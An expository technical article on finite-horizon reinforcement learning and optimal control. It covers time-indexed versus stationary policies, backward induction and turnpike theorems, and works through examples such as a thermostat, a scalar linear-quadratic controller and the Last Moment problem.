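# Time-indexed and stationary policies, and how to define attractors for finite-horizon agents

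## Episodes, policies and closed loops

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its choices by trial and error against a numerical score. Optimal control is an older branch of engineering mathematics that computes such choices from a model of the system. Both fields study the same loop. The agent observes a state, meaning everything about the present that affects the future, such as a room's temperature or a robot's joint angles and speeds, and picks an action. The environment, meaning the agent's surroundings, then moves to a new state and returns a number. If larger numbers are better, the number is called a reward. Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead, which is a reward with its sign flipped.

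A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Some policies depend only on the state, while others also depend on how much time remains. For many purposes this difference is minor, but it matters when we ask whether an agent left running will settle down, into what, and from which starting points. These are questions about attractors, which are, roughly, states or sets of states that a system stays in once it is there and that nearby states approach as time goes to infinity. Researchers usually train agents in runs of a few hundred or a few thousand steps, so questions about an agent's attractors concern its behavior beyond the period over which it was scored.

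### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, this probability does not depend on earlier history. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) also includes the time horizon T, finite or infinite, in the definition. This is good practice because changing T can change the best behaviour even if the rest of the problem stays the same.

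An episode is one training run, from a reset to a stop. The reset returns the environment to a starting state, often a random one. The episode stops either when something happens in the environment (for example, a robot falls over or reaches its goal) or when a counter reaches the time limit T. Software often records both kinds of stop in the same way, which causes many problems.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. The limit may be part of the task, as in a sprint where only the distance covered in 300 steps counts, so nothing after step T matters. Or the researcher may want an agent that works indefinitely, and may use the limit only to restart it often and so give it more varied experience. In that case, nearly everything that matters happens after step T, beyond the end of any single training episode.

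*On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022) distinguishes a decision rule, which is a function from states to actions, from a policy, which is a sequence of decision rules, one for each step. A stationary policy repeats a single rule π at every step, giving (π, π, π, …). A time-indexed policy may use a different rule at each step, and in a T-step problem it is natural to label each rule by the number of steps left, k = T − t after t steps. In both kinds of policy, a rule may give probabilities over actions instead of a single action. A stationary policy keeps the rule fixed, but the agent following it can still move in a cycle forever.

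### Three ways to keep score

The return is the quantity that turns a whole sequence of rewards R₁, R₂, R₃, … into one number, and the agent tries to make its expected value as large as possible. Three versions are common:

- total reward over T steps: R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T
- discounted reward without end: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1
- average reward per step: the limit of (R₁ + … + R_n)/n as n goes to infinity

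*Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) classifies the criteria in the same way, in terms of cost, and adds to the finite-horizon version a terminal cost that depends on the state in which the process ends. Without a terminal cost, a T-step score does not account for that final state.

The three objectives can rank even very simple options differently. Suppose one course of action gives a reward of 10 at the first step and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing at the first step and 1 at every later step. Over T steps the second course earns T − 1, so it is better only if T is larger than 11. Under discounting it earns γ/(1 − γ), so it is worse at γ = 0.9, where it earns 9, and better at γ = 0.95, where it earns 19. Under the average criterion the second course is better, 1 against 0, however large the first course's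 initial reward is.

The average criterion is the most relevant to questions about attractors because it ignores rewards from any finite opening period. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the average reward as depending on the infinitely long tail, whereas a discounted value mixes early rewards with late ones. It also notes that some stationary policy is optimal under each infinite-horizon criterion, but that there may be no optimal stationary policy over a finite horizon, because the best action can depend on the time left.

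*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that discounting can also represent a process that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, like a robot that may break down at any moment. The horizon is then finite but unknown in advance, and the expected time left never shrinks as the agent goes on, whereas under a fixed time limit it shrinks with every step. Pardo and colleagues note that researchers commonly use a discount factor below 1 even in tasks with a fixed time limit T, where the sum of rewards would be finite without it.

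### Closing the loop

A thermostat shows how a policy and an environment combine. Take a room whose temperature is x degrees on a day when it is 10 degrees outside. In each step the room loses a tenth of the difference between inside and outside, and the heater adds u degrees:

x′ = x − 0.1(x − 10) + u = 0.9x + 1 + u

where x′ is the temperature one step later. This is the environment. The thermostat has its dial at 20 and heats in proportion to the shortfall, u = 0.4(20 − x), switching off above 20. This is the policy, and it is stationary, since the device has no clock. Putting the second formula into the first gives, for temperatures up to 20,

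x′ = 0.5x + 9

The action no longer appears, which leaves the closed-loop map, a function from the present state to the next one that can be applied any number of times. From 10 degrees the room goes to 14, 16, 17, 17.5 and so on towards 18. At 18 degrees the heater supplies exactly as much heat as the walls lose, so the map sends 18 to itself, which makes 18 a fixed point.

The room settles two degrees away from 20, the number on the dial, so a designer cannot read the resting temperature off the policy alone. When it is 0 outside, the same thermostat produces x′ = 0.5x + 8 and the room settles at 16. The fixed points and attractors therefore depend on both the policy and the environment.

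Attractors need not be single points. If we replace the device with a cruder one that adds 3 degrees whenever the room is below 20 and otherwise does nothing, the closed loop has no fixed point. The temperature keeps moving between 19 and 22.

Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control*, write the general form as x(t+1) = f(x(t), μ(x(t))), where f is the environment and μ is the policy. (If either is random, the map takes a state to a probability distribution over next states.) The formula defines a single map because μ is the same at every step. If the tenant is moving out after step T and pays for heat until then, they turn the heating down as the date approaches. This policy is time-indexed, so it yields T maps, one for each number of steps to go, and none for step T + 1.

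### The mismatch with training

Gaitsgory and colleagues call an equilibrium asymptotically stable if, at every step, the distance to it stays below a bound that depends on the starting distance and shrinks to zero over time. This condition covers infinitely many steps, so a score over T steps can't determine whether it holds at the remaining ones.

Suppose two thermostats each hold a room at 18 degrees equally well, one on mains power and the other on a battery that lasts 50 steps. In 40-step episodes, both earn exactly the same reward. At step 51, the room with the battery-powered thermostat begins to cool towards 10 degrees. The definition does not require an attractor to be desirable, so 10 degrees counts as one.

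Trained agents show the same split. Pardo and colleagues trained one agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and whose episode ends if it falls. The agent received the remaining time as an input, and each episode had a limit of 300 steps. It learned to hop and then, just before the limit, to throw itself forward for extra distance, which they call a "photo finish". The leap would generally have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued.

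Another agent, without a clock, was trained differently. When an episode timed out, the learning algorithm still counted the estimated reward from later steps. This agent hopped for at least a million steps, although its training episodes lasted only 200 steps according to the paper's introduction, or 300 according to its description of the experiment. This is strong evidence of a durable gait, but the researchers capped each evaluation run at a million steps, so the result can't show that the agent would hop indefinitely.

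### Four things that go by the name of "the policy"

Arguments about whether an agent converges often go wrong because the speakers mean different objects.

The Markov decision process and the number of steps T determine the optimal T-step policy, up to ties, independently of any training. In small problems, one can compute this policy by working backwards from the last step. In general, it is time-indexed.

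Training runs an algorithm on limited data, and it can find only policies that the network can represent. A network that receives neither the time nor any clue to it cannot represent a time-indexed policy, however long it trains. Training may also miss the best policy that the network can represent. In one of the tasks that Pardo and colleagues built, agents without a clock learned different suboptimal strategies depending on the random seed.

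The trained weights alone do not determine the rule that the network applies at deployment. Researchers often let an agent choose actions partly at random during training and switch the randomness off afterwards, which gives a different rule. A time input leaves further choices open. The time-aware agents in the Hopper experiments received the remaining time as a number scaled between −1 and 1, which has no correct value past the time limit. An operator could hold the input at its final value, which would give a stationary rule that always acts as if the episode were about to end. Resetting the clock every T steps would give a rule that repeats with period T. Letting the number run on would give the network inputs outside its training range. All of these rules use the same weights, but their long-run behaviour may be entirely different.

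The last item is the trajectory that the deployed rule produces when it runs past T, a single sequence of states from one start in one environment. If the hopper falls at step 310, we learn about that start under that rule. The hopper may do better from other starts, and the fall is no evidence that the training algorithm failed, because the leap was the right move for a 300-step sprint.

Each inference from one of these objects to another needs its own argument. A given network need not change its behaviour near the end just because the best T-step policy does. Without a clock, it can do so only if the state carries some information about the time, as the distance covered does in a race. Similarly, an optimal policy need not produce a convergent closed loop. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) studies linear systems under an infinite-horizon, discounted quadratic cost.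 The optimal policy there is stationary and a known formula gives it exactly, so there is no training error, yet the closed loop can still be unstable for some discount factors.

### A scalar control example

One small problem, the scalar control example, is enough to exhibit most of these differences in numbers. The state x is a single real number, the action u is another, and

x′ = 2x + u, with cost x² + u² at each step.

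The cost over T steps is the sum of x² + u² for steps 0 to T − 1. There is no terminal cost, so the state after the last action adds nothing to the total. The natural target is x = 0, because the controller can stay there with u = 0 at no cost, while every other state has a positive cost. Without control, the state moves away from that target, doubling at each step, and from x = 1 it passes 1,000 at the tenth step. A stationary rule of the form u = −Kx gives the closed loop x′ = (2 − K)x, so K alone determines its long-run behavior.

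This is the one-dimensional case of the problem that de Brusse and colleagues treat. Gaitsgory and colleagues use the same dynamics in an example, but they penalize only u² and confine x to the interval from −1 to 1, so their results do not carry over. If only u² were penalized and x were unbounded, the optimal policy would be to do nothing while x grew without limit. With the x² term, pushing x back toward zero can reduce the total penalty. Each push adds to the penalty immediately and reduces it only through smaller values of x at later steps. Under a time limit, fewer of those steps remain to be counted as the end approaches.

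## Time-indexed policies and the approach of the end

With k steps to go, the value of a push depends on the cost of the remaining k − 1 steps from the next state, which depends in turn on later pushes. At the end, no pushes are left to choose, so the cost is given. Backward induction starts there and works towards the beginning.

### Working backwards

Let V(x, k) be the lowest total cost that any policy can achieve from state x with k steps to go. Bertsekas (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, calls this the optimal cost-to-go. V(x, 0) is the terminal cost, or zero if the problem has none. For one step to go, we take each state x in turn and try every action u. We add the immediate cost g(x, u) to the terminal cost of the next state f(x, u), and keep the cheapest total. This gives V(x, 1) for every state, together with the action that achieves it. The same calculation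 then gives V(x, 2) from V(x, 1), and in general

V(x, k) = min over u of [ g(x, u) + V(f(x, u), k − 1) ]

If the next state is random, its average cost-to-go replaces the second term. If the problem has rewards instead of costs, the minimum becomes a maximum.

Bertsekas proves by induction that this procedure finds the true optimum. Suppose V is correct for every state with k − 1 steps to go. Any k-step plan consists of a first action u and a tail of k − 1 steps, and the tail's lowest possible cost is V(f(x, u), k − 1). The optimal plan pairs the best tail with whichever first action gives the lowest sum. The underlying idea is the principle of optimality, the principle that the tail of an optimal plan is itself optimal from the state where it begins. In Bertsekas's example, if the fastest route from Los Angeles to Boston passes through Chicago, the part after Chicago is the fastest route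 from Chicago to Boston.

A time-indexed policy needs an action for every state at each step, because nobody knows in advance which state the agent will have reached by then. In *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, Puterman and Chan (2022) describe the policy as a table with a row for each state and a column for each decision time. With 1,000 states and 300 steps, the table has 300,000 entries, compared with 1,000 for a stationary policy.

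The table doesn't use the history before the present state, and it never randomises. Using the history would not improve the expected value because the process is Markov, and nor would randomising, because the average of several actions' values cannot exceed the largest of them. So an agent that knows the state and k has enough information to act optimally over T steps.

### Why the best action depends on k

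If costs and transitions do not change with time, the difference between the immediate costs of two actions in the same state is the same at every k. The difference between their future costs can vary, because V(·, k − 1) is a different function for each k. The best action switches when the difference in future costs starts or stops outweighing the difference in immediate costs.

A two-state model from Puterman and Chan shows how irregular this can be. In state 1, the agent can move, which gives a reward of 5 and always leads to state 2, or linger. Lingering has an 80% chance of giving 5 and keeping the agent in state 1, and a 20% chance of giving −5 and sending it to state 2, for an average reward of 3. In state 2, the agent can sit still for a reward of −5, or gamble. Gambling has a 40% chance of giving 20 and returning the agent to state 1, and a 60% chance of giving −10 and keeping it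 in state 2, for an average reward of 2. There is no terminal reward.

With one step to go, the agent in state 1 should move, since 5 is more than 3. In state 2 it should gamble. State 1 is therefore worth 5 and state 2 is worth 2, as Puterman and Chan calculate. If we carry their numbers back another step, moving from state 1 is worth 5 + 2 = 7 and lingering is worth 3 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.4, so the agent should linger. With three steps to go, moving is better again, by 10.2 to 9.96, and it remains better for any larger number of steps to go.

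The reason is that lingering gives up 2 immediately and raises the chance of being in state 1 at the next step by 0.8, so it is worthwhile only if state 1 is then worth at least 2.5 more than state 2. That advantage is 3 with one step left, 2.2 with two, and between 2.1 and 2.2 with more than two. Lingering is therefore right only with exactly two steps to go, when one step will remain afterward. This would be hard to guess from the rewards, and it shows that a policy need not change smoothly in one direction as the end approaches.

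### The scalar control example

In the scalar control example, x′ = 2x + u with cost x² + u² at each step, the drift is smooth and backward induction needs only one number per stage. Suppose that the cost-to-go has the form P(k)x². This is true at the start with P(0) = 0, because there is no terminal cost. With k + 1 steps to go, the controller minimises

x² + u² + P(k)(2x + u)²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −2P(k)x/(1 + P(k)), which makes the next state 2x/(1 + P(k)). Putting this action back into the cost gives another multiple of x², so the form carries over to the next stage, with

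P(k+1) = 1 + 4P(k)/(1 + P(k))

| Steps to go k | P(k) | Best action | State multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | −x | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −1.5x | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.2 | −1.6x | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4.231 | −1.615x | 0.385 |
| limit | 2 + √5 ≈ 4.236 | −1.618x | 0.382 |

The multiplier with k steps to go is 2/(1 + P(k−1)), since the best action depends on the cost of the steps that follow. At the last step, a push would add u² to the total cost and change only the final state, which adds nothing to the total, so the best action is to do nothing and let the state double. With two steps to go, a push reduces one later cost, (2x + u)². Bringing the state to zero would take u = −2x, but half that push, u = −x, minimizes the sum of u² and the later cost, and it leaves the state where it was. Further from the end, a smaller state reduces the cost of several later steps, so stronger pushes are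 worthwhile.

From x = 1 with T = 5, the optimal policy produces the states 1, 0.385, 0.154, 0.077, 0.077 and 0.154, for a total cost of about 4.23. Someone who saw only the first three steps would conclude that the controller was driving the state to zero, while someone who saw only the last would call the system unstable, though the same policy is optimal throughout. Repeating the rule for k = 3 forever would halve the state at every step, and repeating the rule for k = 1 would make it grow without limit, but the policy uses each rule only once.

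A time limit doesn't always make a controller ease off near the end. The controller here does so because there is no terminal cost. If we add a terminal cost of 9x², the recursion starts from P(0) = 9, and the multipliers over the last three steps become 0.378, 0.357 and 0.2, so the controller pushes hardest, relative to the state, at the last step. An example from Bertsekas goes further. A piece of material passes through a series of ovens, and the cost is the energy used in each oven plus a penalty on the gap between the final temperature and a target. The intermediate temperatures have no cost of their own and matter only because they affect later energy use and the final temperature.

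### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues designed a problem in which the best action changes at the last step. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and each further step there gives a reward of −1. The episode ends after T steps.

We can find the optimal policy by backward induction. The agent has no choice to make in B, so B is worth −k with k steps to go. Jumping from A earns 1 and then loses 1 on each of the remaining k − 1 steps, for a total of 2 − k. With one step to go, jumping is worth 1 and staying is worth 0, so the agent should jump. With two steps to go, jumping is worth 0, while waiting one step and then jumping is worth 1. For larger k, jumping immediately is worse still. The optimal policy therefore waits for T − 1 steps and jumps on the last one. Its undiscounted return is 1 for every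 T, whereas jumping on the first step of a 300-step episode would return −298.

The policy is to stay whenever k is 2 or more. It departs from this rule only at k = 1, and that one departure earns the whole return, however long the episode is. Averaged over the episode, the return is only 1/T per step, which is why it doesn't count under an average-reward criterion. If the episode continues past T, the departure makes the agent lose 1 at every later step. The hopping robot's final leap has the same structure, with a fall in place of the trap.

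Another of their tasks, Queue of Cars, has a milder form of the same effect. A car is stuck in a slow queue and earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit, and that overtaking leaves it where it was in the remaining 10% of cases. With one step left, overtaking is better, 0.8 against 0.5. With two steps left, the driver can stay in the queue first and overtake only if the car doesn't move, for a total chance of success of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Overtaking immediately, and again if the car is still in place, gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. So a driver one slot from the exit should overtake only at the last step. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent with the remaining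 time among its inputs learned to adapt its risk-taking to the time left and the distance to the exit.

### When the clock makes no difference

Sometimes the best action is the same at every k. If the agent's choices affect its reward but not the next state, every action has the same future, so the agent should take the one with the largest immediate reward. An action is also best at every k if it gives a larger immediate reward than the alternatives and leads to a state at least as good. State 2 of Puterman and Chan's model comes close to this. The gamble's expected immediate reward is 7 higher than that of sitting still, and the gamble might also return the agent to the better state, so it is best at every k. A discount factor of zero also makes the best action the same at every k, because future rewards then have no weight.

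The terminal reward can also cancel the effect of the deadline. In *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, Piunovskiy (2021) considers discounted problems with finitely many states and actions and runs the backward recursion from an arbitrary terminal reward. The results always approach the value of the infinite-horizon problem, which is the only function that the recursion leaves unchanged. If the terminal reward already equals that value, every stage has the same value function and the same best actions. The agent then loses nothing when the episode ends, because the terminal reward equals the value of continuing. With any other terminal reward, the best actions may change close to the end, although they settle down as k grows.

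The same method works in the scalar control example, which has no discounting. With a terminal cost of (2 + √5)x², or about 4.24x², P(k) equals 2 + √5 at every stage, and the controller multiplies the state by 0.382 at every step, including the last, so it does not react to the deadline. With a terminal cost of 0, the controller corrects the state less strongly as the deadline approaches, and with 9x² it does so more strongly. Choosing the neutral terminal cost requires the solution of the infinite-horizon problem, which is often what the designer wanted to find. The designer can use an estimate instead, as the training of the clockless Hopper agent did at each timeout.

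Sometimes the best action depends on k, but an agent that plays well never needs to know k. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with two rewarding goals, a penalty of 1 for each move and episodes of three steps. An agent two cells from a goal should move toward it if it has two or three steps left, but stay still if it has only one, because it would be penalized for moving and not reach the goal. An agent that starts within reach and heads straight for the goal is never two cells away with one step left, and an agent that starts out of reach should never move. The best action in each cell is therefore the same whenever such an agent visits it, and Pardo and colleagues note that the optimal policy here does not require time information. If something could push the agent back a cell, it would need to know k.

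### Stationary in which state?

So far we have kept the clock separate from the state x, but we can also include it in a larger state (x, k), which one step turns into (x′, k − 1). The scalar controller's five rules then become a single function of the pair, and the optimal policy for the Last Moment problem becomes "jump at (A, 1), stay at every other (A, k)". Both policies are stationary in the larger state, although the agent behaves exactly as before. Pardo and colleagues picture the larger problem as a stack of T copies of the original one, in which every action moves the agent to the next copy, with a terminal state after the last.

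Whether a policy is stationary therefore depends on what we include in the state. The battery-powered thermostat, which held a room at 18 degrees for 50 steps and then stopped, follows a time-indexed policy if the state is only the room's temperature. If the state also includes the battery's charge, the thermostat follows one fixed rule of heating in proportion to the shortfall while there is charge. Adding k to the state complicates questions about long-run behaviour, because k falls at every step and so no pair (x, k) can recur before the episode ends.

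It also matters whether the state includes elapsed or remaining time. If T never varies, elapsed time is enough, as Pardo and colleagues point out, because the agent can count steps from the reset, and this count determines the remaining time. If T differs between episodes, the state must include the remaining time, because two agents with the same elapsed time may need different actions. If the start is always the same and nothing is random, the policy can depend on time alone. For example, from x = 1 with T = 5, the scalar controller could apply a fixed list of five pushes without observing x, but it would then fail to correct a small disturbance.

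Harada (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, observed that an algorithm for infinite-horizon problems can solve a finite-horizon problem once time is part of the state, but argued that this is inefficient because it ignores known structure in the environment. An algorithm that treats (x, 7) and (x, 3) as unrelated states has to learn about each separately. If the clock affects only when the episode stops, the same action has the same immediate consequences in both states, so one observed step can inform the estimates for every k. Pardo and colleagues say that their own method cannot use this shortcut because they also allow rewards and transitions to change with time. Researchers in dynamic programming and optimal control had long taken for granted that time should be included in problems with a time limit, but Pardo and colleagues credit Harada with first demonstrating its importance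 within reinforcement learning. They add that the field largely overlooked the point for the next two decades.

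## When the best finite-horizon policy is almost stationary

In several examples so far, the best action stops changing once enough steps remain. The agent in Puterman and Chan's two-state model always moves out of state 1 when it has three or more steps to go, and the scalar controller's multiplier settles near 0.382. If this happened in every problem, the best policy for a long episode would be one fixed rule followed by a short closing phase. We could then ask where the fixed rule would lead if it ran forever, even though the policy ends at step T.

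Turnpike theorems get their name from a comparison made by the economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow in 1958 and quoted in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020). On a long journey, it is worth driving to the turnpike (a highway) and staying on it for most of the way, even if this adds some distance at either end.

### The theorem for discounted problems

Take a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ below 1. Let V(s, k) be the largest expected discounted reward from state s with k steps to go, and let V∞(s) be the largest over an infinite horizon. Backward induction computes V(s, k + 1) from V(s, k) as before, except that it multiplies the next state's value by γ.

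Shapiro (1968) proved in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* that if enough steps remain, an optimal action for the finite problem is also optimal for the infinite one. Piunovskiy gives a short proof.

The proof uses the fact that V(s, k) converges to V∞(s). If the two differ by at most ε in every state, they differ by at most γε after the next backward step, because that step multiplies future value by γ. Repeating the step drives the difference to zero, whatever the terminal reward.

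We also need a gap between good and bad actions. For each state, work out what each action is worth if the agent acts optimally forever afterwards. The best actions are worth V∞(s), and every other action falls short of this by some positive amount. Since there are finitely many states and actions, one of these shortfalls is the smallest, and we call it Δ. (If every action is optimal in every state, there is nothing to prove.)

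Choose k large enough that V(s, k) is within Δ/2 of V∞(s) in every state. With k + 1 steps to go, an action that is not optimal for the infinite horizon is worth less than V∞(s) − Δ + Δ/2 = V∞(s) − Δ/2. An action that is optimal for the infinite horizon is worth more than V∞(s) − Δ/2, so the best action with k + 1 steps to go must also be optimal for the infinite horizon. The same holds for every larger k because the error only shrinks.

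The turnpike integer K* is the smallest number such that, whenever more than K* steps remain, every optimal action is also optimal for the infinite horizon. If each state has only one infinite-horizon optimal action, the best T-step policy uses a single rule for the first T − K* steps and may change it only during the last K*.

### How long the closing phase lasts

The earlier example was a choice between a lump sum of 10 now and an income of 1 at every later step. At γ = 0.95 the income is worth 19 over an infinite horizon, so Δ is 9. With k steps to go it is worth 19(1 − 0.95^(k−1)), which first exceeds 10 at k = 16, so K* is 15. The general argument shows only that K* is at most 30, because it requires the largest error in any state, which starts at 20 here, to shrink below 4.5.

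K* can change sharply with γ. At γ = 0.9 the lump sum is better for every k, so K* is 0. At γ = 0.91 the income is better over an infinite horizon, but only by 0.11, and it takes 49 steps to overtake the lump sum, so K* is 48. At γ = 0.9091, K* is 96. The two options tie at γ = 10/11, and K* grows without limit as γ approaches that value from above. Lewis and Paul (2019), in *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, show that in all but some exceptional finite problems, the turnpike integer also approaches infinity near certain "taboo" discount factors, although it is finite at each fixed discount factor. They warn practitioners against choosing the length of a plan from a point estimate of γ.

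Near such a value, the two options are worth almost the same, so the wrong choice loses little reward. But it may take the agent to a different state. Here the lump sum leads to a state that gives no reward, and the income leads to one that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, so the choice still matters to someone who wants to know where the agent ends up.

### Ties that never settle

If two actions tie exactly over the infinite horizon, the theorem permits either, and Piunovskiy notes that there may be no single action that is optimal at the first step for every large T. For example, suppose that γ is 0.5 and two states, X and Y, form a loop. In X the agent earns 1 and goes to Y, and in Y it earns nothing and goes back to X. From the start state, the agent can enter the loop at X for no immediate reward or at Y for an immediate reward of 1/3. Over an infinite horizon, both choices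 are worth 2/3.

An agent that enters at X earns its rewards on steps 2, 4, 6 and so on, while one that enters at Y earns 1/3 on step 1 and then 1 on steps 3, 5, 7 and so on. Entering at X is better if the episode length T is even, because the agent has just collected a reward when the episode ends, and entering at Y is better if T is odd. The best first action therefore keeps alternating as T grows, however large T gets. If the two entrances led to separate loops, which loop an optimal agent spent the rest of the episode in would depend on whether T was odd or even.

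### Without discounting

When γ is 1, the total reward usually grows without limit as k grows, so V(s, k) does not converge. Piunovskiy therefore looks at the increments V(s, k + 1) − V(s, k), which measure how much one more step is worth from each state. If their span, the largest increment minus the smallest, tends to zero, an extra step eventually adds nearly the same amount wherever the agent starts. Piunovskiy proves that there is then a number K such that, with more than K steps to go, every optimal rule is average-optimal. This means that repeating the rule forever gives the highest possible average reward per step from every starting state.

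If the agent forever repeats a rule that is optimal with k + 1 steps to go, its average reward lies between the smallest and largest increments. The best achievable average lies in the same range, so the rule falls short of it by at most the span. Since there are finitely many rules, every rule that is not average-optimal falls short by at least some fixed positive amount. Once the span is smaller than that amount, backward induction selects only average-optimal rules.

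In Puterman and Chan's model, going from one step to two adds 2.4 in state 1 and 3.2 in state 2, a span of 0.8. Going from two steps to three adds 2.8 and 2.88, a span of 0.08. An agent that always moves in state 1 and gambles in state 2 averages about 2.86 per step, and one that lingers instead of moving averages about 2.67. The difference of 0.19 is larger than the second span but not the first, so the span argument rules out lingering when there are three or more steps to go, which is also when lingering stops being optimal.

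The conclusion can fail when the span does not tend to zero. Piunovskiy's counterexample is a walk down the whole numbers that ends when the position falls below zero. A plain step moves 2 down and earns 2. A risky step earns slightly more, h, and moves 2 down with probability 1 − ε or 3 down with probability ε, where h is less than 2 + ε. When the end is far away, plain steps are best at even positions, as we would expect, because the total distance is limited and plain steps earn more per unit of it on average. But at odd positions the risky step is the only optimal action, no matter how far away the end is.

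This happens because positions 0 and 1 each leave room for exactly one more step. A walker who starts from an odd position and takes only plain steps wastes one unit of distance, but a risky step may use up that unit and put the walker on an even position. With ε = 0.5 and h = 2.2, the risky step is better by 0.2 at position 3, 0.1 at position 5 and 0.05 at position 7, and the advantage keeps halving at higher odd positions without ever reaching zero.

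Piunovskiy turns distance into steps to go by cutting the line into blocks of three positions. The block number serves as k, and the position within the block serves as the state. Beyond the first block, the best rule alternates forever between one rule for odd k and another for even k. Alternating between them is average-optimal, but repeating either one alone is not. The only rule that is average-optimal when repeated is to take plain steps everywhere, and backward induction never selects it. Repeating the first rule of a very long optimal plan would therefore give a suboptimal stationary policy.

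Piunovskiy also shows that this failure does not occur if the best average reward is the same from every starting state and no average-optimal rule makes the state return at fixed intervals, as plain steps do when they preserve parity.

### Trajectories that approach, stay and leave

These theorems are about rules, but most work in economics and control is about trajectories. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2012), a survey of the field, distinguishes turnpikes on strategies from turnpikes on the distribution of states. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) precisely defines the turnpike property for trajectories. A problem has this property if there is an equilibrium xᵉ such that, for every distance ε, optimal trajectories spend at most a fixed number of steps farther than ε from xᵉ. This number may depend on how far away the trajectories start,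 but not on T. If we lengthen the episode, optimal trajectories therefore spend nearly all the added time near xᵉ.

In one of Grüne's examples, an investment of x returns 5x^0.34 after one period. The investor reinvests some of this and spends the rest, to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the amounts spent. For most of the episode, the optimal investment stays near 2.23, the constant level that allows the most spending per period. At the end it falls to zero, because money left over after the last period has no value.

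Faulwasser and Grüne find three causes of such departures in variants of a fishery model. Near the end, the fleet can lower its running cost for a short time by leaving the best steady fish density, since it no longer has to preserve the stock. A terminal cost may also be lower at another density, or a constraint may require a different final density. In the variant with the constraint, the best steady density is 3.64 but the final density must be 3.

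In the scalar control example, the closing phase is hardly visible in the trajectory. Starting from x = 1 with T = 20, the state ends below one ten-millionth, even though the last step doubles it. An observer would see the state go to zero and stay there, with no sign that the last rule is unstable. A disturbance just before the last step would reveal the instability, because the controller would let the disturbance double.

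### Strict dissipativity

The condition that researchers most often use to prove the turnpike property for nonlinear systems is strict dissipativity. It treats the system as if it stored energy. Write ℓ(x, u) for the cost of a step and ℓᵉ for the cost of a step at the equilibrium. The problem is strictly dissipative if there is a storage function λ, which has a lower bound, such that

λ(x′) ≤ λ(x) + ℓ(x, u) − ℓᵉ − α(|x − xᵉ|)

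for every state and action. Here α is zero at zero and increases without limit. The excess of the step's cost over ℓᵉ acts as a supply of energy, and the system loses some energy at every step that it spends away from xᵉ.

Grüne derives the turnpike by summing this inequality over an optimal trajectory. The total cost is at least Tℓᵉ plus the sum of the α terms minus a constant. If the controller can reach xᵉ at limited cost and then stay there, the optimal cost is also at most Tℓᵉ plus a constant. The sum of the α terms therefore stays below a constant that does not depend on T. Each step farther than ε from xᵉ adds at least α(ε) to that sum, which limits the number of such steps.

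In the scalar control example, λ can be zero and α(r) can be r², because the cost x² + u² is never less than x². The total cost from x = 1 is below 4.24, so the state can be farther than 0.1 from zero on at most 423 steps. This bound holds for every T but is very loose, since the true number is never more than four.

The lower bound on λ is essential. Grüne uses the same dynamics, x′ = 2x + u, but penalizes only u² and keeps x between −2 and 2. The storage function −x²/2 works here, and optimal trajectories stay near zero until the control switches off and the state drifts outwards. Without the limits on x, this function would have no lower bound and the turnpike would disappear, because the best policy would be to apply no control.

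Faulwasser and Grüne report conditions under which a problem has a turnpike over finite horizons exactly when it has one over the infinite horizon. In discrete time, the infinite-horizon version requires every optimal trajectory to converge to the same steady state. Under these conditions, the steady state where an optimal trajectory over a long finite horizon spends most of its time is also where an optimal controller without a deadline would settle.

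Recent work extends the theory to systems with noise, where the state can't come to rest. In *Stability and performance of stochastic economic MPC* (2025), the turnpike is a random process, and a stochastic form of strict dissipativity implies that optimal solutions stay near it. *The turnpike control in stochastic multi-agent dynamics* (2025) establishes dissipativity on average for a group of interacting agents. According to *Uniform-in-time convergence and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (2026), turnpikes in stochastic optimal control were largely unexplored until recent work by Sun, Wang and Yong. This can only be true of control theory in a narrow sense, since Kolokoltsov and Yang list many stochastic turnpike theorems from economics, and Shapiro's theorem already allowed random transitions.

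Some of these results also give a convergence rate. *Turnpike properties for zero-sum stochastic linear quadratic differential games* (2025) studies two opposed players in a system that switches randomly between regimes, and proves that the finite-horizon solution approaches the stationary one exponentially fast as the remaining time increases. In the scalar control example, the gap between P(k) and its limit also shrinks exponentially, eventually by a factor of about seven with each extra step. *Turnpike Properties for Exploratory Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control with Indefinite Cost Functionals* (2026) studies controllers that sample their actions from a distribution, much as a learning algorithm does when it explores.

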